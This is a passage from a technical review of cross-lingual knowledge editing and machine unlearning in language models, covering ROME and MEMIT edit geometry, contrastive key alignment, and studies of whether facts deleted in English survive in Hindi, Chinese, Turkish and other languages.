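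- v₁ is the value that would make the model answer "Everest", a list of 4,096 numbers.
- W k₁ is the value that the layer returned before the edit, so r₁, the edit residual, is the change it needs.
- C again describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many of them use. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia.
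- The denominator is a single number. It scales the change so that the layer now returns exactly v₁ for the key k₁.

When any other key k reaches the edited layer, the output changes by r₁ multiplied by a number that depends on k, so the edit can't change the output in any other direction. MEMIT and AlphaEdit write many facts at once, so they can add a mixture of residuals, but all of those residuals come from the English edits.

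### How much of the edit reaches a Hindi question

Let k₂ be the key that the layer forms for the Hindi version of the name. The fraction of the English edit that takes effect is the same α that measured how much of a forward edit reached reversed questions in LLaDA, now calculated for k₂:

α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

In Llama-3.1-8B, Verma and colleagues found that the fraction of an English edit that carried over to German, α, peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, α stayed below 0.08 at every layer. At layer 20, where the team made its ROME edits, α was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu.

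The team suggests that grammar explains the order. English and Chinese put the verb between the subject and the object, while Hindi and Urdu put it at the end. But four languages are too few to tell whether grammar or spelling is responsible, since German writes most names as English does and identical names should produce similar keys.

Editing many facts at once adds interference. For MEMIT, the team measured how much of each edit reached the translation of its own fact and how much reached the translations of other facts, then divided the overall size of the second set of amounts by that of the first. With 50 facts in a batch, if a question received as much of every unrelated edit as of its own, this ratio would be 7. It was 4 to 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu, so a typical Hindi question received no more of its own edit than of a typical unrelated one. But MEMIT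 worked badly in this setup even in English, where only 5% of CounterFact edits made the new answer more probable than the old one.

### What a Hindi edit would have written

A researcher who made the Everest edit in Hindi would obtain a different residual, r₂. The English edit delivers α r₁ to the Hindi question, so the shortfall is

g = r₂ − α r₁

Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part that points the same way as r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

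r₂ = γ r₁ + r⊥

By Pythagoras's theorem, the size of the shortfall relative to the English edit is then

(‖g‖ / ‖r₁‖)² = (γ − α)² + (‖r⊥‖ / ‖r₁‖)²

The parallel term is zero if the Hindi question receives exactly the right amount of the English edit. The orthogonal term doesn't depend on α, so no amount of the English edit can reduce it. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on editing within one language, similarly separates the "address problem" of deciding which internal states should receive an edit from the "write problem" of deciding what the edit should contain.

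The table gives the team's averages for ROME edits made in English at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The relative gap is calculated from the three columns before it. The last column is the percentage of CounterFact edits after which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Tested in | α | γ | Orthogonal part | Relative gap | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
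| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 0.95 | 72.62% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.92 | 49.61% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.90 | 46.70% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 0.99 | 33.59% |

For Hindi, the parallel term is (0.231 − 0.025)², or 0.042, and the orthogonal term is 0.901², or 0.812. They add up to 0.854, and the gap is the square root of that, 0.92. Without any edit, α would be zero and the gap would be 0.93, so the English edit closes almost none of it. Even the ideal α, 0.231, would leave a gap of 0.90. These figures are only illustrative, because a gap calculated from averages is not the same as the average gap across facts.

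### Making the keys match

If different keys were the main obstacle, training the model to produce similar keys in all languages should let edits through. Verma and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the feed-forward steps of layers 16 to 25 on translated facts, a procedure they call contrastive alignment. For a batch of B facts, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)/τ) ]

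Here hᵢ is the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name for fact i in one language, and h′ᵢ is the state for its translation. Sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant, 0.07, that magnifies differences. The loss is low when each fact is closer to its own translation than to the translations of other facts. In a batch of two facts, a fact with a similarity of 0.6 to its own translation and 0.5 to the other gives a bracketed fraction of 0.81 and a loss of 0.21. The team added ordinary next-token training on Wikipedia text to protect the model's other abilities.

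The keys became far more alike, but the effect on the edits was mixed:

| Tested in | α before | α after | Gap before | Gap after | New answer preferred before | New answer preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 72.62% | 61.17% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 49.61% | 50.19% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 46.70% | 59.22% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 33.59% | 39.51% |

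For Hindi, γ after alignment was 0.261 and the orthogonal part was 0.952. The question now received 0.618 of the English edit but needed only 0.261, so the parallel term rose to 0.127. Adding the orthogonal term of 0.906 and taking the square root gives a gap of about 1.02, slightly more than the 0.99 without any edit.

The procedure brought the states used for the keys together but did not change the values, so one would expect an orthogonal part to persist. Results with other methods and with Gemma were equally uneven. ROME edits to Gemma became less successful in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer, while MEMIT edits improved in several.

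Alignment also damaged the models. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every language. In Urdu it fell from 45% to 37%, where random guessing would score about 33%. Gemma's ability to predict Urdu text collapsed after more than three passes through the training data.

### Is the layer or the length of the answer to blame?

The orthogonal part might be large only because layer 20 is a poor place to edit some facts. Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing doesn't identify the best layer for an edit, so Verma and colleagues calculated the orthogonal part at seven layers for each of 82 facts and kept the lowest value. This lowered the average from 0.86–0.93, depending on the language, to 0.77–0.80. An editor working only in English would gain less, because the test chose the layer using the Hindi or German residual, which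 that editor would not have. The best layer for Hindi also varied from layer 4 to layer 24, so no single layer would have worked well for most facts.

Answer length doesn't explain the mismatch either. Across 382 facts with answers of 1 to 16 tokens, the orthogonal part barely changed with length, except in Chinese, where it rose slightly.

The team tried to learn a rule that converts an English residual into a German or Hindi one, using a linear predictor, a small neural network and an average over the most similar training facts. At layer 20, the best of these explained only 3.6% of the variance in the German residuals and about 1% in the Hindi ones. The team also proved that the predictable part of the target residual limits how well any correction based only on the English residual can work. That limit doesn't apply to corrections that also use the Hindi key or the Hindi prompt.

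The 3.6% for German looks surprisingly low given its γ of 0.470, which means that German and English residuals overlap substantially. Part of the overlap may be common to every edit, so it would not help predict the edit required for a particular fact. The predictors also used residuals compressed from 4,096 numbers to at most 100, which may have removed some of the shared structure. The results therefore show that simple predictors fail, but not how much of the Hindi residual a better one could recover.

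### Does the mismatch explain which languages fail?

German is the main problem for this explanation. Its orthogonal part (0.913) is slightly larger than Hindi's (0.901), yet English edits often take effect in German and rarely in Hindi. The orthogonal part is large in all four languages, so it can't explain why English edits take effect more often in some than in others.

The amount of the edit that arrives looks like a better explanation, because α is eight times as high for German as for Hindi. But alignment raised Hindi's α to almost three times the original German figure, and the Hindi answers hardly changed. A further calculation from the same averages makes the problem clearer. The share of a native edit that the English edit supplies, measured along the native edit's own direction, is

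share = α γ / (γ² + (‖r⊥‖ / ‖r₁‖)²)

This is about 9% for German before alignment and 17% for Hindi after it. Based on these figures, the edit should have affected the Hindi question at least as strongly as the German one. The comparison is rough because alignment also changes the rest of the model, but something after the edited layer probably matters too.

An edit computed in one language may miss others partly because they write the answer differently. German and English spell many names the same way, so an edit that makes the model more likely to write an English name also makes it more likely to give the correct German answer. In Hindi, the model has to write the answer in another script, which the English edit never trained it to do. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that tokenization and the steps after the edited layer affect the result. Accepting the English name as an answer to the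 Hindi question would help test this explanation.

English edits had almost no effect in Hindi, even though the model preferred the new answer for 49.61% of Hindi questions afterward. The team also measured how much each edit changed the model's preference, using the logarithm of the ratio between the new answer's probability and the old one's. An English edit raised this figure by an average of 0.38 in German but changed it by −0.02 in Hindi, where an edit made in Hindi raised it by 0.73. The model must therefore have preferred the "new" answer to many Hindi questions before the edit, probably because it didn't know the right one. After alignment, the share of successful edits in German fell, but the average change in preference rose from 0.38 to 1.18.

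Across individual facts, the gap is only weakly related to failure. Verma and colleagues defined a transfer penalty as how much more an edit in the target language raises the probability of the right answer than an English edit does. The penalty's rank correlation with the relative gap was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the language. Even at 0.22, the ranking of facts by gap accounts for about 5% of the variation in their ranking by penalty.

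Such a weak relationship is mathematically possible. A small gap guarantees a small penalty, at least for small changes, but a large gap may lie in directions that don't affect the answer, so an edit that points the wrong way by this measure can still produce the right word.

### Two English sentences also need different edits

The comparison between English and Hindi residuals assumes that a difference between them comes from the language. But ROME finds each value through a separate search. Meng and colleagues describe a search for a vector that makes the new answer probable after one particular prompt, with random snippets of text placed before it. The search is penalized for changing how the model completes a general statement about the subject, such as "The Space Needle is a". Many vectors could meet these conditions, so two searches for the same fact in the same language might return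 different ones.

Verma and colleagues tested this with 21 facts that have a unique reversal, such as a country and its capital. For each fact, they compared the residual of the original English edit with the residuals for six other versions:

| Other version of the fact | γ | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.556 | 0.718 |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 |
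| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 |

Most of the mismatch appears without any change of language. Rewording an English sentence gives an orthogonal part of 0.718, about three quarters of the Hindi figure. Reversing the sentence in English gives almost the same orthogonal part as translating it into German. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese have larger orthogonal parts, exceeding the English rewording by 0.246 on average (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. These sizes are approximate because the sample has only 21 facts.

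This control doesn't repeat the search on exactly the same sentence with new random snippets, which would show how much of the 0.718 comes from the search itself. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give a reason to expect that some of it does. They found that the value vector for an edited fact depends on the text before the question, and that a MEMIT edit makes these differences larger. In their tests, a distracting sentence before the question cut the success rate of MEMIT edits from about 91% to 69%. For example, after an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, a question about the iPhone can bring back the old answer.

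Keys also change when a prompt is reworded in the same language. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys for 500 English prompts with those for reworded versions in GPT-J. Their average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. ROME edits made at later layers in that range also carried over less to the rewordings. These similarities leave out the weighting by C, so they aren't comparable with Hindi's α of 0.025. But the results suggest that part of the apparent language barrier in later layers is a sensitivity to wording that ROME also has in English.

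### What the edit vectors reveal about storage

*CLM-Bench* draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of geometry, that models store Chinese and English knowledge in separate subspaces. Its evidence comes from MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B. The researchers flattened the weight changes for Chinese and English edits into two long lists of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity, which was between 0.027 and 0.042. Nearly perpendicular weight changes fit separate storage, but they also have a simpler explanation. For a single edit, the change is a residual multiplied by a key pattern, so

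cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(residuals) × cos(key patterns)

If two edits' residuals had a similarity of 0.3 and their key patterns 0.1, the similarity between the edits would be the product, 0.03. The averages for Chinese in Verma and colleagues' table imply a similarity of about 0.29 between the residuals. Two edits can therefore share a good deal of content and still look unrelated because they attach it to different keys.

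*CLM-Bench* also found that an edit made in both languages was almost exactly the sum of the separate edits, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. MEMIT's formula produces this result whenever the two sets of keys overlap little, so the result adds no further evidence of separate storage. The researchers did not compare two wordings in the same language, and they analyzed layer 12 because, of the four layers they edited, it was where the two languages differed most.

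A residual records the change needed to override the model's answer, and that change need not resemble the stored fact. He et al. found that the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after 46% of ROME edits, and they suggest that the edit adds a stronger signal and leaves the old knowledge in place. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an edit at layer 17 changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, words related to South Africa first appeared among the model's ten leading candidates at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24, much earlier than a recalled fact would normally surface. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a more general effect. A sparse mask, which blocks a small part of the model's computation, recovered the original answers for edited facts that were not used to train the mask. ROME and MEMIT may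 therefore work by exploiting the attention steps that retrieve a fact, without changing the fact itself.

For the editing methods, the conclusion is fairly firm. An English edit can deliver only English residuals, and very little of them reaches Hindi or Urdu questions. Making the keys more alike is not enough, so a correction that has to hold in Hindi needs information from Hindi, through either a separate edit or training on parallel text.

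The same measurements are consistent with the model storing one shared copy of a fact or a separate copy for each language. If a large orthogonal part meant a separate copy, the model would need separate copies for German and English, even though edits often transfer between them, and nearly separate copies for two wordings of an English sentence. Verma and colleagues don't claim that the model stores separate copies, and they say their results don't rule out shared representations. A Hindi edit has to make the model write Hindi words, so it may need a different residual even if the model keeps one copy of the fact and puts it into words separately for each language.

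Low α is stronger evidence of a separation, but only between the keys. A layer can return the same value for two very different keys, much as two index entries can point to the same page. When α is low, ROME changes the value returned for the English key and barely changes the one for the Hindi key, whether or not the two values were the same before the edit. Comparing those original values, W k₁ and W k₂, would be more informative because they come from the model's training and not from the search for a new answer.

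## Does a fact deleted in one language survive in the others?

A fact deleted in one language often survives in others. After researchers delete a fact in English, models tend to lose much of it in languages that use the Latin alphabet and keep more of it in languages with a different script, such as Chinese, Russian or Hindi. How much survives also depends on the model, the deletion method and how researchers score the answers. Researchers have recovered many answers that a model had stopped giving, so the deletion may be incomplete even in English.

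Most of the evidence comes from translated versions of TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can choose the languages in which a model learns about them. Some studies teach every fact in every language, so the model may store several copies, while others teach each fact in only one language. This difference might explain why the studies disagree about how far a deletion spreads to other languages.

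### Facts taught in every language

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into nine more languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then deleted the facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors in one language and asked the model about them in all ten.

They used three deletion methods. One was GradDiff, the mix of reversed and ordinary training from the Challenger experiment. GradDiff-KL also penalizes the model for drifting away from its original predictions. NPO uses a gentler penalty, which with the study's settings is

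2 · log(1 + r)

Here r is the old answer's current probability divided by its probability in a fixed reference model. The penalty is 1.39 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.02 when r has fallen to 0.01. The pressure to forget therefore fades as the answer becomes unlikely, which does not happen in reversed training.

The researchers scored the model by how probable it found the right answer, adjusted for the number of tokens n:

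score = P(answer | question)^(1/n)

The table gives scores for deletions made in English. The "never taught" column comes from a copy of the model that never learned about the two authors, so a perfect deletion would produce the same scores.

| Question in | Before deletion | Never taught | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
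| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly within the language of the deletion, which describes Hindi better than French. With GradDiff, the French score moved 84% of the way to the score of the model that never learned the facts, while the Hindi score moved only 18%. The Hindi answers still became less likely, because small drops in the probability of each token compound. For an answer of 20 tokens, a fall in per-token probability from 0.98 to 0.86 cuts the probability of the whole answer from about 67% to 5%.

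Some of the spread comes from general damage to what the model knows. GradDiff also lowered the score on facts that the model should have kept, from 0.98 to 0.74 in English and from 0.97 to 0.87 in French. NPO hardly affected those facts, but it also removed less of what it was meant to remove.

Individual answers can look more clear-cut than the averages. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has won the Prix Goncourt. After GradDiff deleted him in English, the model named a made-up prize when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After a deletion in French, it failed to name the prize in either language.

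The three methods affected the languages in a similar pattern, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. If the comparison included cases where the fact was deleted and tested in the same language, those cases would explain part of the agreement, because every method scores low on them.

The researchers also compared the spread of deletions with a database of differences between languages. Similar grammar best predicted how far deletions spread, ahead of two measures based on the languages' sounds, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Korean is an exception. Like Hindi, it has its own script and puts the verb at the end of the sentence, yet deletions made in English spread to Korean far more than to Hindi.

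### Facts taught in one language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about the invented authors in only one of five languages. They then deleted two authors in one language by training the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the right answer. They repeated this with five different choices of authors.

Their score compares meanings instead of words. A separate model estimates the probability that two sentences imply each other (E), contradict each other (C) or do neither (N):

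score = (average of E in both directions) · (1 − C) · (1 − N)

If E is 0.9 in both directions and C and N are 0.05, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. A refusal has a high N, so it scores close to zero. Human judges agreed with this model in 89% of cases.

The table gives scores out of 100. The last two columns show how much a deletion changed the score in the language of the training text.

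| Language of the training text | Score in that language before | Score in English before | Change after deletion in English | Change after deletion in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 93 | −90 | −90 |
| German | 90 | 16 | −41 | −86 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | −55 | −95 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | −10 | −90 |
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | 0 | −77 |

The Turkish result is the most surprising because the model could barely answer questions about these authors in English, yet a deletion in English removed more than half of its Turkish score. Since the model had read about them only in Turkish, deleting a separate English copy can't explain the loss. The deletion must have affected something the model also uses to answer in Turkish.

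The training may have changed something other than the stored fact. It taught the model to say it doesn't know when a question mentions a certain author, and Turkish and German questions probably spell most names as English does, so the name alone could trigger a refusal. Questions that write the name in Cyrillic or Chinese characters would avoid the refusal, as they mostly did. One method seems to have suppressed facts about the space shuttle Challenger in a similar way, by making the model react to its name. Two other methods that don't teach refusals produced broadly similar patterns, so refusals aren't the whole explanation, but those methods could also depend on the name.

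Xiang and colleagues conclude that deletions spread best between languages that share both a script and a family. Their figures suggest that script matters more, because deletion in English affected Turkish, an unrelated language in the same script, at least as much as German. They also conclude that deletions in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese, spread further. The figures support this for English, but Chinese deletions spread about as far as Russian ones, or less far.

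According to Farashah and colleagues, Lu and Koehn (2025) had earlier found that false information entering a model in one language spread to others, that deletion in English did not remove it, and that the spread depended largely on how much text was available in a language. Farashah's team did not find that the amount of text had such a dominant role.

### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

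Xiang's team also taught the model about the authors in all five languages at once, so the languages can be compared directly within one study. The table shows how much a deletion in English changed the score in four other languages. The team also tested a second model, Gemma2-9B, but ran that experiment only once.

| Question in | Qwen, learned in that language only | Qwen, learned in all five | Gemma, learned in that language only | Gemma, learned in all five |
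|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −41 | −45 | −79 | −70 |
| Turkish | −55 | −49 | −83 | −76 |
| Russian | −10 | −19 | −60 | −39 |
| Chinese | 0 | −8 | −42 | −11 |

Learning a fact in both English and German made little difference for Qwen. Deleting the fact in English did slightly more damage in German than before, whereas a separate German copy should have reduced the damage. This suggests that English, German and Turkish share one store, or at least a route to it.

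Gemma's results fit a mixed arrangement better, with separate copies of the facts for languages in non-Latin scripts. The model again lost most of its score in German and Turkish whether or not it had learned the facts in all five languages, but learning them in all five protected its Chinese answers and, to a lesser extent, its Russian ones.

How a model learned a fact therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The studies' results are also more similar than their conclusions. Both found that deleting facts in English has a large effect in some languages and a small one in others, but Farashah and colleagues emphasize the languages where the facts survived.

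### Knowledge from ordinary pretraining

The models learned all these facts through fine-tuning, shortly before the deletion. Models may store facts they learn from web text differently, and Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning affects those facts differently.

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) ran an experiment that probably comes closer to this case, as described in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They tried to delete general knowledge from multilingual models using only English text, and the models forgot it only weakly in other languages. The models may store a separate copy of the knowledge for each language, or they may store one shared copy and have lost access to it only from English.

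Farashah and colleagues tested stereotypes about nationalities, which models pick up in pretraining. Their multiple-choice questions named a trait, such as wealth, and asked where a person with that trait came from. One option was the stereotype and another was "Unknown". After training in English to choose "Unknown", Aya gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages.

This effect spread much further than the deletion of the authors, but it is weak evidence of a shared store. The training rewarded the habit of answering "Unknown", and a model can apply that habit in Japanese without losing the stereotype. Aya also chose the stereotype at different rates in different languages before the training, which makes the size of the spread hard to compare.

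### When a model answers in another language

A model can also seem to have forgotten a fact because it gives the answer in a language the test doesn't accept. Hwang and colleagues invented 40 people, each with seven attributes such as a birthday, a religion and a hobby, and taught the facts to two models in English, German, Chinese, Korean and Russian. They then deleted the facts about some of these people using only English text.

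After the deletion, Qwen2, one of the models, started answering in Chinese whatever the language of the question. When the researchers compared its replies word for word with the expected answers, it scored 0.00 in every language except Chinese. It also scored close to zero on the people it was supposed to remember, which showed that something was wrong with the test. When ChatGPT judged the replies by meaning instead, 43% of the answers to English questions about the deleted people still contained the right information, as did 90% of those about the people to keep.

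According to the team, the deletion made the English words of the answer less probable, and the model could meet this objective by giving the same answer in Chinese. Llama 2, which had seen little text in other languages, hardly switched languages, while the more multilingual Llama 3.1 answered English questions in Spanish. When Qwen2 had learned the facts in English only, it kept answering in English.

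The answer could have reappeared in Chinese because the deletion only blocked retrieval in English from a shared store. But the model had learned every fact in Chinese too, so it could also have kept a separate Chinese copy. The 43% score overstates what survived, because a model that guessed would get about 20% of the seven attributes right. There were only two genders, three religions and three levels of education to choose from. The scores for deleted facts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 questions.

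The same problem could affect other studies. Farashah and colleagues measured the probability of an answer in the language of the question, so their score would not count a correct answer in any other language. One of their deletions in Indonesian led the model to answer an Indonesian question in English, although it named the wrong city. Xiang and colleagues used a score that compares meanings across languages, which should reduce the problem.

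### Translation can raise or lower the spread

Translating a benchmark also changes what the model has to recognize. In Farashah and colleagues' French questions, Google Translate turned the name Al-Kuwaiti into "Al-Koweïtien", as if it were an ordinary adjective. A deletion tied to the English spelling could fail on the French questions about him even if the model stored the fact only once. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every name in its English form in all five languages, but that makes it easier for a deletion to carry over to other languages just because the name is spelled the same.

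Translating a surname makes it harder for a model to tell that two texts are about the same person, but human reviewers may not notice the change because the sentence keeps its meaning. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 translations per language for Farashah and colleagues, approved them, and suggested only small changes of style.

Parallel translations are also more alike than independently written texts, which could make deletions spread further in these tests than in real data. Xiang and colleagues accept this limitation to get a controlled comparison, and note that some real documents exist in closely parallel versions. Some translated answers are also easier to guess than others. The model that had never learned about the two authors scored 0.31 in Hindi and about 0.10 in most other languages, so a high score in Hindi is weaker evidence that a fact survived.

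### Has the fact gone, or has the model stopped saying it?

A deletion can remove a fact from the weights, or it can leave the fact there and block the answer. Researchers call the second case suppression, and Xiang and colleagues found several signs of it.

Models can find facts they seem unable to state. Before any deletion, Qwen scored 11 when asked in German about authors it had learned about in English. Telling it to answer in English raised the score by 61 points, so the German question had reached the fact, but the model had failed to put the answer into German. Deletions also tended to carry over more strongly between pairs of languages with larger gains of this kind, with a correlation of 0.50. These results favor one store with a separate read-out for each language, at least for English and German. Facts learned in Chinese gained only 10 to 12 points, so the other languages had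 less access to them.

The team then compared the model's internal states before and after a deletion. At the last token of a question, the states were nearly the same through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and differed sharply only near the end, where the model produces its answer. We would expect this if the deletion blocked the model from expressing the answer. However, the researchers acknowledge that similar states don't prove the model still retrieves the fact. A second comparison method also showed earlier changes, by layer 10 for Chinese questions.

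The strongest sign that the deleted facts survived is that intervening in the models' internal states while they answered recovered about half of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The researchers neither retrained the models nor gave them the deleted answers, and random interventions of the same size recovered much less, so many of the facts must have remained in the weights. These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention on the same questions they used to measure recovery. The same kind of intervention also restored answers in the other languages, which suggests that the deletion added one general block rather than a separate one for each language.

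Work in a single language also suggests that deleted information can remain in a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used six methods to delete scientific abstracts and computer code from the model Yi-6B, then briefly trained it on the deleted texts again. For two of the methods, accuracy on those texts returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. The retraining may have taught the model the texts afresh, so this is weaker evidence than recovery without training. Training on other texts also restored performance, though more slowly. The team found it very hard to delete information permanently without damaging other knowledge, and they report only one apparent success.

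As with edits, this makes it harder to count copies of a fact. If a model still answers in Hindi after the fact is deleted in English, that may be only because the block didn't cover Hindi, not because the model stores a separate Hindi copy.

### Removing the part that languages share

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to separate the weights that several languages use for a fact from those that only one language uses. They judged success by TOFU's own test, which starts from the ratio

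truth ratio = (average score of several wrong answers) / (score of a reworded right answer)

The scores are length-adjusted probabilities, as in Farashah and colleagues' study. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one scores 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A model that doesn't know the answer should have a ratio closer to 1. TOFU compares the ratios for all the deleted questions with those of a model that never learned the facts, and counts the deletion as successful if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models.

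The researchers deleted 20 authors at a time. Most methods failed this test even when the deletion and the questions were both in English, so their failure in other languages is weak evidence about storage. The researchers' own method, UNLEARN, passed. The table gives its p-values for Llama 3, including Hindi written in Latin letters.

| Deletion in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi in Latin letters | Hindi in its own script |
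|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.154 |

The English deletion passed the test for Hindi in Latin letters but failed for Hindi in its own script. Aya 23, another multilingual model, showed the same difference between Chinese in Latin letters and Chinese characters. Grammar can't explain the difference because it is the same in both scripts. Llama 3's skill in each script may explain part of it, since before any deletion the model scored higher on general questions in Hindi written in Latin letters than in Hindi's own script.

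Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, later argued from these results that passing one test doesn't show that information can't be retrieved. The same fact may be accessible through another language or script, a paraphrase or a deliberate attack, so they want benchmarks to report which of these the researchers tried. They also had bilingual reviewers check 400 translations per language. Between 93% and 99% passed, so mistranslation probably doesn't explain most of the differences.

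UNLEARN works on the weights directly. It first finds the directions in the weights that training on the facts would change. It then splits each direction v into a part that overlaps with another direction u and a remainder:

remainder = v − (v · u / u · u) u

For example, if v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the overlap is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Lizzo and Heck used this procedure to find the directions shared by all the languages and what was left over for each language.

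Removing the part shared across languages made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, while its other abilities stayed close to normal. Removing the part specific to one language made the model forget the facts in that language and modestly reduced its ability there, but had little effect on the other languages.

The two results together favor a shared store with a separate read-out for each language. If each language had its own complete copy, removing the common part should have left those copies working. Removing the remainder should not have affected only one language if all languages used a single store in exactly the same way.

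The directions may instead capture what the model needs to answer this kind of question, such as how to respond when asked about an author's life. Removing this shared ability would affect every language, even if each had its own copy of the facts. The models' high scores for general ability count against this explanation, because that measure includes questions about the other invented authors. Applying Xiang and colleagues' recovery test to a model without the common part would be a stronger check. If the answers stayed lost in every language, the common part probably held the facts themselves.

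### Deleting in several languages at once

Deleting a fact in several languages also removes it more thoroughly from other languages than deleting it in one does. When Qwen had learned the authors in all five of Xiang and colleagues' languages, deleting them in only English, German or Turkish cut the Chinese score by 8, 8 and 5 points respectively, while deleting them in all three cut it by 58. Lizzo and Heck similarly found that deleting in every language but one improved forgetting in the remaining language, whichever one they left out.

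This would be expected if each single deletion mainly blocked one language's route to the fact, and several together damaged something the routes share. But a joint deletion also gives the model more examples to forget, so the extra training could explain part of the gain. The Chinese result varied widely with the choice of authors, with a margin of 20 points either way, and deleting in the same three languages cut Gemma's Chinese score by only 38 points.

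Deleting a fact in all five languages removed nearly the whole score in each language, in both models. In Hwang and colleagues' study, it also almost eliminated the switching between languages. We can't tell from scores alone whether such a deletion removes the fact or suppresses it in all five languages. This method also requires knowing which languages the model learned the fact in, and Hwang and colleagues point out that this is hard to know for a real person's data.
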